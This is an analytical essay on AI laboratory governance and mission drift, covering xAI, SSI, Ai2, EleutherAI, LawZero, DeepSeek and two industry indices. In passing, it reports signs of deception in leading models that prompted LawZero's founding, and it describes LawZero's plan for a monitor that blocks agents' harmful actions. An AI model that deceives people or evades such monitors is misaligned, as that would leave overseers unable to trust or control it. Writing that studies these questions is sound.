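In March 2025 xAI merged with X, the social network Musk had bought as Twitter in 2022. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business in a deal that reportedly valued xAI at around $250 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. Regulators were also looking into xAI's chatbot, Grok, which had spread sexualised images.

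xAI is now part of a company that most people know for rockets and satellites. Musk holds 85.1% of SpaceX's votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies*, its amended prospectus, explains that he can elect the entire board for as long as he keeps majorities of the relevant votes. He has much more control there than Sutskever and Brockman offered him at OpenAI in 2017, and no date by which he must give it up.

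Control of this kind protects a company from impatient shareholders. Nobody could outvote Musk if he wanted to delay a model for safety or if he wanted to skip the tests, and his views can change quickly. He had called Anthropic "woke" and "evil", but in May 2026 xAI agreed to rent it all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had already left for a newer one. *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes Musk's explanation that nobody he met at Anthropic had "set off my evil detector". Axios puts the contract at $1.25 billion a month, a large sum for a group that lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

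These figures are public because SpaceX had to disclose them to sell shares. The SOC Investment Group complained that the filing still left out important facts about xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. In March, Musk had posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after a wave of departures. The filing did not mention the post or discuss whether xAI's assets had lost value as a result. Employees could leave, and more than 50 went to competitors after the SpaceX merger, as Ostrovsky reports, but they had no means of holding Musk to the mission.

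### Musk's criticism of OpenAI and his defence

xAI ended its benefit status while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. He had filed his first lawsuit in February 2024, withdrew it in June and sued again that summer. OpenAI argued that he was trying to undercut its growth and help xAI, as PBS reports. At the trial in 2026 Musk's side also failed to keep xAI's safety record out of evidence, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). When his lawyer argued that AI might kill everyone, the judge replied that it was "ironic" that Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space", as quoted in The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026).

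Under questioning, Musk confirmed that xAI is for-profit and has not open-sourced its newest models. He also seemed to admit that xAI "partly" trains its models on output from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, brought up Musk's attempt in February 2025 to buy OpenAI's assets with profit-seeking investors, which suggested that he did not mean to run them as a charity.

Savitt then asked why Musk had never founded a nonprofit to pursue AGI if the form mattered so much to him. "I did. I created OpenAI," Musk answered, and asked why he would create another one. Piedmont Exedra considers this Musk's best moment of the cross-examination. He also testified that he had no objection to outside investors in a charity's subsidiary if the cap on their returns was low enough to be meaningful. His complaint was about taking charitable gifts and using them to build an ordinary business,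 and xAI never asked for such gifts.

This is a good answer to the charge that Musk was a hypocrite for running a for-profit company, but it does not explain why xAI kept quiet. Musk had asked a court to hold OpenAI to what it told the public in 2015, and for over a year he let the public keep believing something about xAI that was no longer true.

### One goal and one product

Sutskever chose a different kind of protection. On its website, Safe Superintelligence describes itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a safe AI far more capable than people. It plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them, and claims that its business model insulates safety, security and progress from "short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever told Bloomberg in 2024 that the company would "not do anything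 else" until it had built that product, as Global Village Space reports.

The reasoning behind the claim is that a laboratory with customers has launch dates to meet and must give those customers some of the chips and engineers its researchers want. When a rival releases a better model, it has to respond or lose sales. Any of these pressures can shorten a safety test, and a company that sells nothing doesn't face them. Sutskever had some experience of this at OpenAI, which never came close to giving his Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

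Hetzner (2024) noted that SSI did not say in its founding statement how investors would earn a return, or whether it would cap that return as OpenAI then did. Chirag Mehta, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches*, objected that "no one can meaningfully describe" what a safe superintelligence is. If he is right, SSI will decide for itself when its only product is finished and whether it is safe.

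Investors were not put off. SSI raised $1 billion within four months, at a valuation of $5 billion, and about $2 billion more in 2025, at $32 billion. Alphabet and Nvidia were among the backers, as a source told Reuters for Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. In July 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced a further investment and a supply of its newest chips that would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. The companies did not disclose the amount, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. That would bring the total to $8 billion, the figure The Economist gives, according to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

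### Secrecy and a small staff

SSI is the most secretive of these laboratories. In early 2025 it had about 20 employees and discouraged them from naming the company on their LinkedIn profiles. Job candidates had to put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before entering the office. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report relayed in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. By August 2026 the company had more than 50 employees, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) notes that SSI published no research in its first two years.

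The founders hired slowly. Gross told Reuters in September 2024 that they spent hours checking whether candidates had "good character", and that they wanted people who cared about the work more than the hype. A small group chosen this way is less likely to leak secrets or split into factions, but it is also less likely to include someone who will tell Sutskever he is wrong. Because SSI publishes nothing, outsiders can't point out his mistakes either. Bostrom's warning that developers easily fool themselves about safety applies strongly to SSI.

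Safety could justify some of this secrecy, because a real advance towards superintelligence might be dangerous in careless hands. It would also be extremely valuable, so SSI would have a commercial reason to hide it. Who has seen the research is slightly better evidence of SSI's motives. Nvidia says that it invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. No independent safety evaluator is publicly known to have had similar access. SSI may have arranged such access privately, but it would have little to lose by saying so.

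### Pressure that comes later

SSI claims to be protected only from short-term pressure, and it does have that protection. But its investors still expect a large return eventually. Suppose those who bought shares at a valuation of $32 billion want 20% a year. SSI would then have to be worth about $80 billion after five years and about $198 billion after ten. If it sells nothing in the meantime, all of that value depends on one product. A company like Anthropic can delay one model and still have income from the others, but if SSI delayed its only product, it would delay its investors' entire return.

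SSI also never asked its investors to wait indefinitely. In the same Reuters interview, Gross said SSI wanted investors who would support "a couple of years" of research before it brought its product to market. Even sympathetic venture capital funds usually have to return money to their own backers within about ten years.

In 2025 Meta tried to buy SSI, and Sutskever refused. Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left at the end of June for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory, and Sutskever took over his job. Sutskever later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Gross had "in some sense said yes" to Meta, had gained a lot of cash by doing so, and was the only person from SSI to go. His departure shows that a company without products still has to compete for people, and that a rival can offer them money now instead of a stake in a company that may never make money.

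In that conversation, in November 2025, Sutskever also softened the plan to release nothing before superintelligence. He still saw the advantage of staying out of the market's daily competition, but he said that even a straight shot would involve releasing the system gradually. He now thought it more important to let people see powerful AI before it was finished. A company that waited for superintelligence could also wait a very long time if it arrived later than forecast. Both reasons are sensible, and the first is close to OpenAI's old argument for staged release. They also suit investors who want the company to have a product to sell. Selling a weaker model first would contradict what he told Bloomberg in 2024, though releasing a superintelligence in steps would not.

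News of SSI's first model came from investors. In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release one that month. Later in August Martin Casado, a partner at SSI investor Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had received access to the most important model release of the year. He did not name the model, and 机器之心 only infers that it was SSI's. Globes reported an estimate that investors were pressing SSI for a product. The press had reported no launch by the autumn, so either Baker was wrong about the date or SSI decided to wait.

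Suppliers can also put pressure on a lab. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that SSI relied mainly on Google's chips until the Nvidia deal, which also helps Nvidia defend its chip business against Google. Sutskever called the new chips a "big bet". If the first large training run disappoints, SSI will probably need more chips and money from companies that have their own reasons to want a product.

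### What patience allows, and what outsiders could check

A defender of SSI could say that pressure that comes late is still much better than constant pressure. In two years SSI has not had to rush a release, and its researchers could try ideas that would have been hard to justify at a company with a chatbot to improve. Sutskever told Patel that SSI's research funding is closer to that of its larger rivals than it seems, because they spend much of their money on running products, and that testing a new idea does not require the largest computers. Other investors also seem willing to fund such work. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories that together raised $23 billion over two years, although fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial.

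Sutskever also has more bargaining power than most founders. Investors bought shares in SSI mainly because of him, so they cannot easily threaten to replace him. He turned down Meta and kept nearly all his staff. A founder in this position can make choices that OpenAI's managers could not. But his bargaining power protects any decision he makes, and he can change his mind under pressure, as he did over Altman's dismissal. If he does so again, or if he leaves, nothing is known to bind SSI to its mission.

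Outsiders should be able to get SSI's certificate of incorporation from the state that issued it. The certificate would show whether SSI is a public benefit corporation and what voting rights each class of shares has. When SSI releases a model, they could ask whether independent evaluators had it before investors did, how long the company waited between finishing it and selling it, and whether it published the tests. It would be good evidence for SSI's claim to be insulated from commercial pressure if the company delayed a release for a long time over a stated safety problem while a rival launched something similar. A release soon after a missed target or just before a funding round would count against the claim.

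Until then, the law will require little disclosure from SSI. California's SB 53 requires reports on internally used models only from developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. SSI has no revenue, so it can train a very powerful model and keep it inside the company without sending the state such a report.

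## Nonprofit and open laboratories: Ai2, EleutherAI, LawZero and DeepSeek

SSI publishes almost nothing and asks outsiders to trust its founder. Four other organisations (Ai2, EleutherAI, LawZero and DeepSeek) have made openness or independence from the market part of how they work, and so far they have mostly kept to it. They are a useful test of Lévesque's conclusion that all laboratories eventually choose money over their mission.

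| | Purpose | Legal form and funders | Scale of computing | What it publishes | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | AI research for the common good | US charity; Paul Allen's fortune, the US government, Nvidia | 1,024 chips for its 2025 flagship | Weights, data, code and checkpoints | A place among the strongest models |
| EleutherAI | Open study of language models | Volunteer group, then a nonprofit from 2023; companies and private donors | 96 chips for its largest model, in 2022 | Weights, data, code and checkpoints | The attempt to match GPT-3 in size |
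| LawZero | AI that is safe by design | Nonprofit in Montreal; philanthropists | No large training run publicly known | Research papers | Products and income from sales |
| DeepSeek | Building AGI | Private Chinese company; the hedge fund High-Flyer | 2,048 chips for its V3 model | Weights and methods, but not training data | Exclusive use of its own methods |

### What Ai2 means by fully open

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle is a tax-exempt charity (Ai2, 2023), the same basic legal form that OpenAI had in 2015. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen created it in 2014, and it appointed the computer scientist Ali Farhadi as chief executive in 2023 (Ai2, 2023).

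When a laboratory releases only a model's weights, other people can run and alter the model but can't see what it learned from. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) accepts that this is useful, because it makes users less dependent on a single provider. For its Olmo language models, Ai2 goes further. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a release of everything that went into the model:

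- the final weights, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training
- the training text, about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the pool of 9 trillion from which Ai2 selected it
- the data for the later stages, in which the model learns to follow instructions and reason step by step
- the code for preparing data, training and testing, together with the training logs.

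An outside body, the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry, also lists the training data as released and documented.

Some questions about a model can be answered only with access to its training data as well as its weights. Many laboratories improve a model's reasoning by having it practise on problems and rewarding correct answers. Researchers who tried this on open-weight models found that meaningless rewards could work as well as real ones. One explanation is that the test questions were already in the models' training data, but nobody could check because the developers had not published it. Ettinger and colleagues therefore released a practice set from which they had removed anything that also appeared in the earlier training text.

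Checkpoints let researchers study how an ability develops. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of OLMo 2, ranging from 1 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens, to study when the model's internal states begin to predict activity in one brain hemisphere better than in the other. The researchers chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no better model of its size with enough public checkpoints.

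Such openness costs money even after training. Hugging Face agreed in August 2026 to roughly triple Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes, according to Ai2 (2026). Ai2 argues that openness also saves other people money. *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work, which a closed laboratory keeps to itself and its rivals have to repeat.

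### How far behind Olmo is

Ai2 produced the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think in about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Ettinger and colleagues calculate the cost as $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure mostly covers applying a recipe Ai2 had already worked out. If exploration had made up 82% of the whole effort, the total cost would have been about $15 million.

For that money Ai2 got a model that competes with others of its size. An improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics competition, while Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 70.9%. Qwen scored higher on graduate-level science questions, 67.3% to 57.5%, and on programming. Ai2 trained its model on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen. These results come from Ai2's own tests, and the comparison is with models from 2025.

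Olmo is far behind the leading models of 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 6.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and 0% on a difficult test of command-line work, according to LLMBase's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think*. OpenAI, by contrast, had to restrict GPT-6 Astra because it was too good at hacking. Peter Clark, Ai2's interim chief executive, said on Ai2's blog in May 2026 that its projects show "you can be open and still operate at the frontier". Nathan Lambert, who led much of Olmo's later-stage training, disagrees. In his parting essay, Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he calls the models "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with others of their size, and says that fully open methods for the later stages of training are falling further behind. The test results support Lambert, who also had less reason than Clark to flatter the models.

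### One fortune and several departures

Ai2's funding came first from Paul Allen's company Vulcan and later from his estate. It now comes mainly from the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation for which Allen left instructions. GeekWire, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the situation, reported in March 2026 that the fund was replacing general yearly support with money for individual proposals, and was expected to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund has not confirmed this. Its spokesperson said that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

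Farhadi resigned that month. Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the largest scale, and that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to ask whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable money. Within two weeks Microsoft had hired Farhadi, the chief operating officer and two leading researchers, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led Olmo. They joined the team of DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Lambert left within a few months. He had not got a large project going since Olmo 3, when he realised that changes were coming.

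Ai2 cannot match what these people could earn elsewhere. *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, a research post it advertised in November 2026, pays $159,650 and requires a commitment to releasing code, data and weights. This is a postdoctoral salary, so it isn't directly comparable with the stake of more than $10 million that one OpenAI employee described in court, but a charity has no shares to offer staff at any level. Lambert doesn't blame colleagues who leave for industry, and says he nearly did so himself.

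Ai2 has found other funding. In 2025 it won $152 million over five years to build open models for science, with $75 million coming from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from Nvidia. The new computing cluster near Austin began operating in May 2026, GeekWire reported. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google gave about $5 million in November, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn one of its weather models into an open tool for climate projections. Ai2 therefore depends less on one estate and more on companies with their own interests. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs open models, so for now it gains when Ai2 succeeds. The sums are also small for this industry. Anthropic's revenue averaged over $120 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, so it took in the equivalent of the five-year award in about 30 hours.

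Ai2 has kept its promise of openness. On 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, five small language models with their checkpoints, code and logs. The next day it published a research agent with its data and code, described in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. However, the largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters and the agent has 4 billion, compared with 32 billion for the Olmo of a year earlier. Since the spring, the lead stories in Ai2's *Newsletter archive* have mostly been about robots, climate and scientific discovery. That fits what the fund reportedly wants, although Ai2 worked on such subjects before and may still be preparing a larger language model on the new cluster. Ai2 has not drifted by the test for mission drift, because its purpose never required building the largest models and outsiders can inspect as much of each release as before.

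### EleutherAI's change of direction

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had not released. The group had no legal form, payroll or computers of its own. It first used chips that Google lends to researchers, then hardware from the cloud company CoreWeave. It published the Pile, a training set of about 825 gigabytes of text, followed by increasingly large models. The largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

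EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute in March 2023 rather than looking for investors to close that gap. The mathematician and AI researcher Stella Biderman led it, and companies including Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva supported it. By then Meta and an international research project called BigScience had both released models of about GPT-3's size, so another one would have added little. EleutherAI said it had turned towards understanding and testing large models as more people gained access to them.

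EleutherAI's best-known work since then is Pythia, a set of 16 models published in 2023, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them on the same kinds of text in the same order and saved each one at 154 points during training, so researchers can compare small and large models that have been trained on the same material. Pythia would be a poor product, but Ai2 names it as a forerunner of Olmicro, and the brain study used it to check its results.

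The main pressure on EleutherAI's openness came from copyright law. The Pile included Books3, a collection of pirated books, and authors could see what was in it because EleutherAI had published its sources. Companies that hid their training data were harder to accuse. In 2025, EleutherAI responded with the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed or public domain text, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it. It could leave out useful but legally doubtful text because it wasn't competing to build a better chatbot.

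### LawZero and the cost of a guardrail

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 after becoming alarmed by signs of deception in leading models. He chose a nonprofit so that the work would be "insulated from market and government pressures". LawZero started with about $30 million from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. Having several donors is a safeguard, since none of them can close the organisation alone. But some of them have ties to the AI industry. Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and Google's former chief executive and his wife founded Schmidt Sciences.

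LawZero wants to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Most companies are developing agents, which pursue goals. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It could serve as a guardrail for agents. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the action would be blocked if the probability exceeded a set limit.

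A weak guardrail may not understand what a strong agent is doing, and Bengio told the Guardian at the launch that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He planned to demonstrate the method first, starting from open-source models, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. At the price Ettinger and colleagues use, $30 million would cover about eleven final training runs like Olmo 3's, with nothing left for staff. Bengio reportedly expected the money to last about 18 months, until roughly the end of 2026.

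LawZero's plan therefore faces the same problem OpenAI faced in 2017. A smaller model might be enough to avoid it, because judging an action is sometimes easier than planning one. LawZero could also give its method to the large laboratories and let them pay for the training, but then they would decide whether to use it and where to set the limit on harm. If LawZero trains the system itself, it will need a government or a very rich backer, and either could attach conditions even though LawZero is a nonprofit.

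### DeepSeek's openness and the Chinese state

DeepSeek is the hardest of these cases to explain by legal form, because it is an ordinary private company. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded. No publicly known charter or trust requires it to publish anything.

DeepSeek has published a great deal. It described its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later, and released the weights of both. Anyone could use and alter R1, even commercially. The often-quoted cost of V3, $5.576 million, covers only the final training run, which DeepSeek disclosed in its paper. DeepSeek has not released its training data, so it is less open than Ai2 or EleutherAI.

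Liang gave his reasons to the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024. He said that a closed model gives only temporary protection against a disruptive technology, and that DeepSeek's real advantage was what its team had learned. He described open source as more a matter of culture than business, and said it earns respect and attracts talented people. He may have been sincere, but openness also suited a little-known company that needed recruits and had no large customer base to protect. OpenAI's founders had also used openness to recruit. DeepSeek had less reason to close later because it was funded by High-Flyer and did not have to promise outside investors a return.

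After R1 became famous, the Chinese state took a close interest. Liang met China's premier in January 2025 and attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February. Much of what followed rests on press reports that neither DeepSeek nor the government has confirmed:

- The Information reported in March 2025 that some employees could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. The Wall Street Journal had reported that officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.
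- The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. According to the paper's sources, the attempt failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and lost months.
- The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia chips, which US rules barred it from buying. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this.

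If the reports are accurate, the US government restricted the chips DeepSeek could buy, while the Chinese government urged it to use chips that did not yet work well enough. The travel limits would also show how a state can treat researchers as a national asset even while their company gives its models away. Chinese law also shapes the models, so DeepSeek's chatbot avoids subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings, although people who download the weights can retrain a model to discuss them.

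None of this has ended DeepSeek's openness so far. In 2026 it released the weights of its V4 models and an account of its methods. But the company has never made a binding promise to continue. Officials could decide that a future model is too valuable or too dangerous to export, and Liang could change his mind if DeepSeek took a clear lead and had something to lose by sharing its work.

### Why these missions lasted

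Legal structure explains little of this record. OpenAI and Ai2 were both charities, but only OpenAI created a company for investors. EleutherAI was open before it had any legal form, and DeepSeek is open although it has no duty to be. The more important difference is that OpenAI wrote into its Charter that it must be at the cutting edge, whereas Ai2's board asked whether keeping pace was worth the money and EleutherAI stopped trying to match the largest models.

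Ai2's nonprofit form still mattered because it affected what happened to people who wanted to compete. Farhadi had no shares that would gain value if the institute became a company, so he left to join a company instead. Xnor.ai, an earlier commercial project, had also left Ai2 and become a separate business, which Apple bought for an estimated $200 million. Ai2 lost talented people, but those who remained had less reason to change its purpose. This arrangement works only as long as someone pays for research that earns no return, and a funder can redirect a charity's work without changing its charter.

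DeepSeek doesn't fit the explanation that missions last when laboratories stay out of the race. It competes with much larger companies, and it trained V3 on twice as many chips as Ai2 used for Olmo 3. It did, however, avoid outside capital for its first years. DeepSeek has kept publishing, but publishing also serves its interests, so its case is limited evidence about missions in general. Releasing weights also does not show that a company would delay a dangerous model.

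So competition does not always erode a mission, but a laboratory that avoids competing gives up some influence. EleutherAI and Ai2 can explain how language models learn, but they have no say in what OpenAI or Anthropic releases. Lambert argues in another Interconnects essay that only a consortium of companies can provide stable funding for open models near the frontier. That would give open laboratories more computing power, but their funders would again resemble investors, with products to sell and reasons to care what the laboratories publish.

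## What comparative studies show

Ai2 and EleutherAI kept to their missions partly by giving up on building the largest models. In a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, which studies AI in the public interest, Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not give this up. She asks whether a company's legal structure affects what it does, and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market".

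### Three companies and their structures

Lévesque compares the legal structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their conduct, and finishes with ways to enforce their missions. The comparison makes sense because the three companies sell similar products in the same market and state nearly the same mission. If structure mattered a great deal, OpenAI and Anthropic should handle conflicts between mission and money differently from Google, whose parent is an ordinary corporation. To show how strong the pressure is, she reports that OpenAI had a net loss of $1.34 for every dollar of revenue in 2024.

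Three companies are too few to show what laboratories in general will do. Even if each had only a 50% chance of putting money ahead of its mission, all three would do so one time in eight. The companies also share investors, suppliers and competitors, so they are not really independent cases. And Lévesque chose leading companies, which leaves out laboratories that protected their mission by declining to compete for the lead.

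Lévesque's claim that the companies resolve "any tensions" in favour of financial interest is also too strong. Anthropic turned down the Defense Department's terms in February 2026 and lost government business. She could answer that the refusal helped it recruit staff and win customers, but if every costly decision counts as good publicity, no evidence could prove her claim wrong.

The advance summary of her report, *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), makes a more modest claim, that structure alone does not force companies to honour their missions. One failure under each of the three companies' structures is enough to support this. OpenAI dropped its profit caps, Anthropic its pause commitment and Google its ban on weapons work. Structure can still help, though. The attorneys general could keep a charity in control of OpenAI only because OpenAI's structure already included one.

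Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the mission further, but also to give outsiders new means of enforcement. Investors in a listed company can organise against its management, and securities law requires the company to disclose more and makes it liable for misleading statements. If a company falsely told investors that it tests every model thoroughly, shareholders who lost money when the truth came out could sue.

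Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls shareholder lawsuits a hollow remedy, because the harm from AI is usually diffuse and long-term and falls on people other than the shareholders. Shareholder votes may not achieve much either. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, points out that shares with extra votes deny public investors an effective say, and that a Nasdaq rule lets very large new companies into its main index after 15 trading days. Funds that track the index then have to buy the shares almost at once, whatever they think of the company's governance. At Anthropic, public investors could not outvote the founders even if they all agreed. The disclosure rules are therefore more promising than shareholder activism, since journalists and state officials can use what a company discloses without owning shares.

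### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers more companies but scores only what they publish about their main foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. This third edition came out in December 2025 and was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and effects. The table gives the scores of the laboratories discussed so far, with Meta for comparison.

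| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Place among 13 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 4th |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 5th |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 7th |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | 8th |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 9th |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Joint last |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 40 | |

The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder, dropped some developers that had scored very well in 2024, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, at an average of about 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to about 49, a third of the 18-point overall drop. The large companies did get worse, with the average for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI falling from about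 50 to 38, though Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* cautions that the new criteria affect every comparison with earlier years.

OpenAI's position relative to its rivals is more informative, because all companies are judged on the same criteria in a given year. OpenAI was ahead of Google and Anthropic in the first edition (Fortune, 2023) but behind both by 2025. This fits its gradual turn to secrecy.

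The scores give little support to the idea that legal form determines openness. IBM, an ordinary corporation, came first with 95 points, while Google, also an ordinary corporation, scored 41. Anthropic, which has a trust and a public benefit charter, scored 46. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies, at around 75, 35 and 15 points, and Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it. Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee a high score either, as DeepSeek's and Meta's results show.

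### Grades for governance

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, tries to grade governance itself. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

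| Company | Governance and accountability | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| Z.ai | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | Not graded |

Four of the eight companies graded in both editions did worse in the later one, and only Meta improved. Anthropic has the best governance grade, a B, but this is weaker evidence for its trust than it appears, because only one of the four governance indicators concerns the company's structure and mandate. The other three concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raise concerns. The experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades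 confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the trust contributed to Anthropic's grade.

Companies that answered the survey also had an advantage, because 16 of its 34 questions were about whistleblowing. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer, and none of them got more than a D− for governance. Low grades may therefore partly result from not answering, although Z.ai answered and still failed.

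The institute's own views affect some indicators outside governance. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could refuse to sign it for good reasons and still test its models carefully.

### Why the indices measure disclosure better than conduct

Both indices rely mostly on what companies publish or tell the researchers. The transparency index does so by design. Exame notes that the index measures what a company discloses, so a model's score need not reflect its quality. The safety index's task is harder because it is supposed to assess practice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the safety index's grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

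A description of a governance structure is easy to grade but shows little about how people use the structure. In an evidence sheet for the structure indicator, the Future of Life Institute (2026) describes the independence and formal powers of Anthropic's trustees. That description would be just as true in a year when the trustees left seats empty, as they have done. Whitehead makes a similar point about the banks that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, most of which had met the criteria for good governance on paper.

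The safety index covers some company conduct. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They could take this into account only because the case was public.

Grading companies by their known failures would instead penalize disclosure. Suppose two companies each have ten serious incidents in a year, and one reveals eight while the other reveals two. A count of known incidents would make the more honest company look four times as dangerous. A transparency score would rank it higher but wouldn't show that ten incidents were too many. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need someone other than the companies to record the incidents.

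A survey of a company cannot produce a reliable answer when the company itself does not know what happened. According to the safety index, reporters asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use did not break Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

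The experts also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release against its executives' wishes. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) raises the same question about Anthropic, where the founders and the trust each hold some of the power. The documents show who has the right to refuse, but they cannot show whether anyone would use that right, and a refusal inside a company usually leaves no public trace.

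### Whether investors and staff defeat the guardians

Legal scholars have tried to predict this from incentives. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) calls arrangements like those OpenAI and Anthropic adopted early on "aligned structuring". The *Harvard Law Review* chapter on amoral drift argues that employees and cloud suppliers with equity can defeat these arrangements. Soon after Altman's return, Harvard Law School professor Roberto Tallarita argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that even creative structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive, and that directors who are independent of investors do not automatically care about society. He recommended making safety profitable instead of relying on directors to resist profit.

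*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), an earlier paper by Tallarita, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, offers more systematic evidence. It examines more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in US states that let directors consider employees, customers and communities when selling. The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, executives and themselves. They rarely negotiated protections for anyone else, and the few they obtained had hardly any practical effect.

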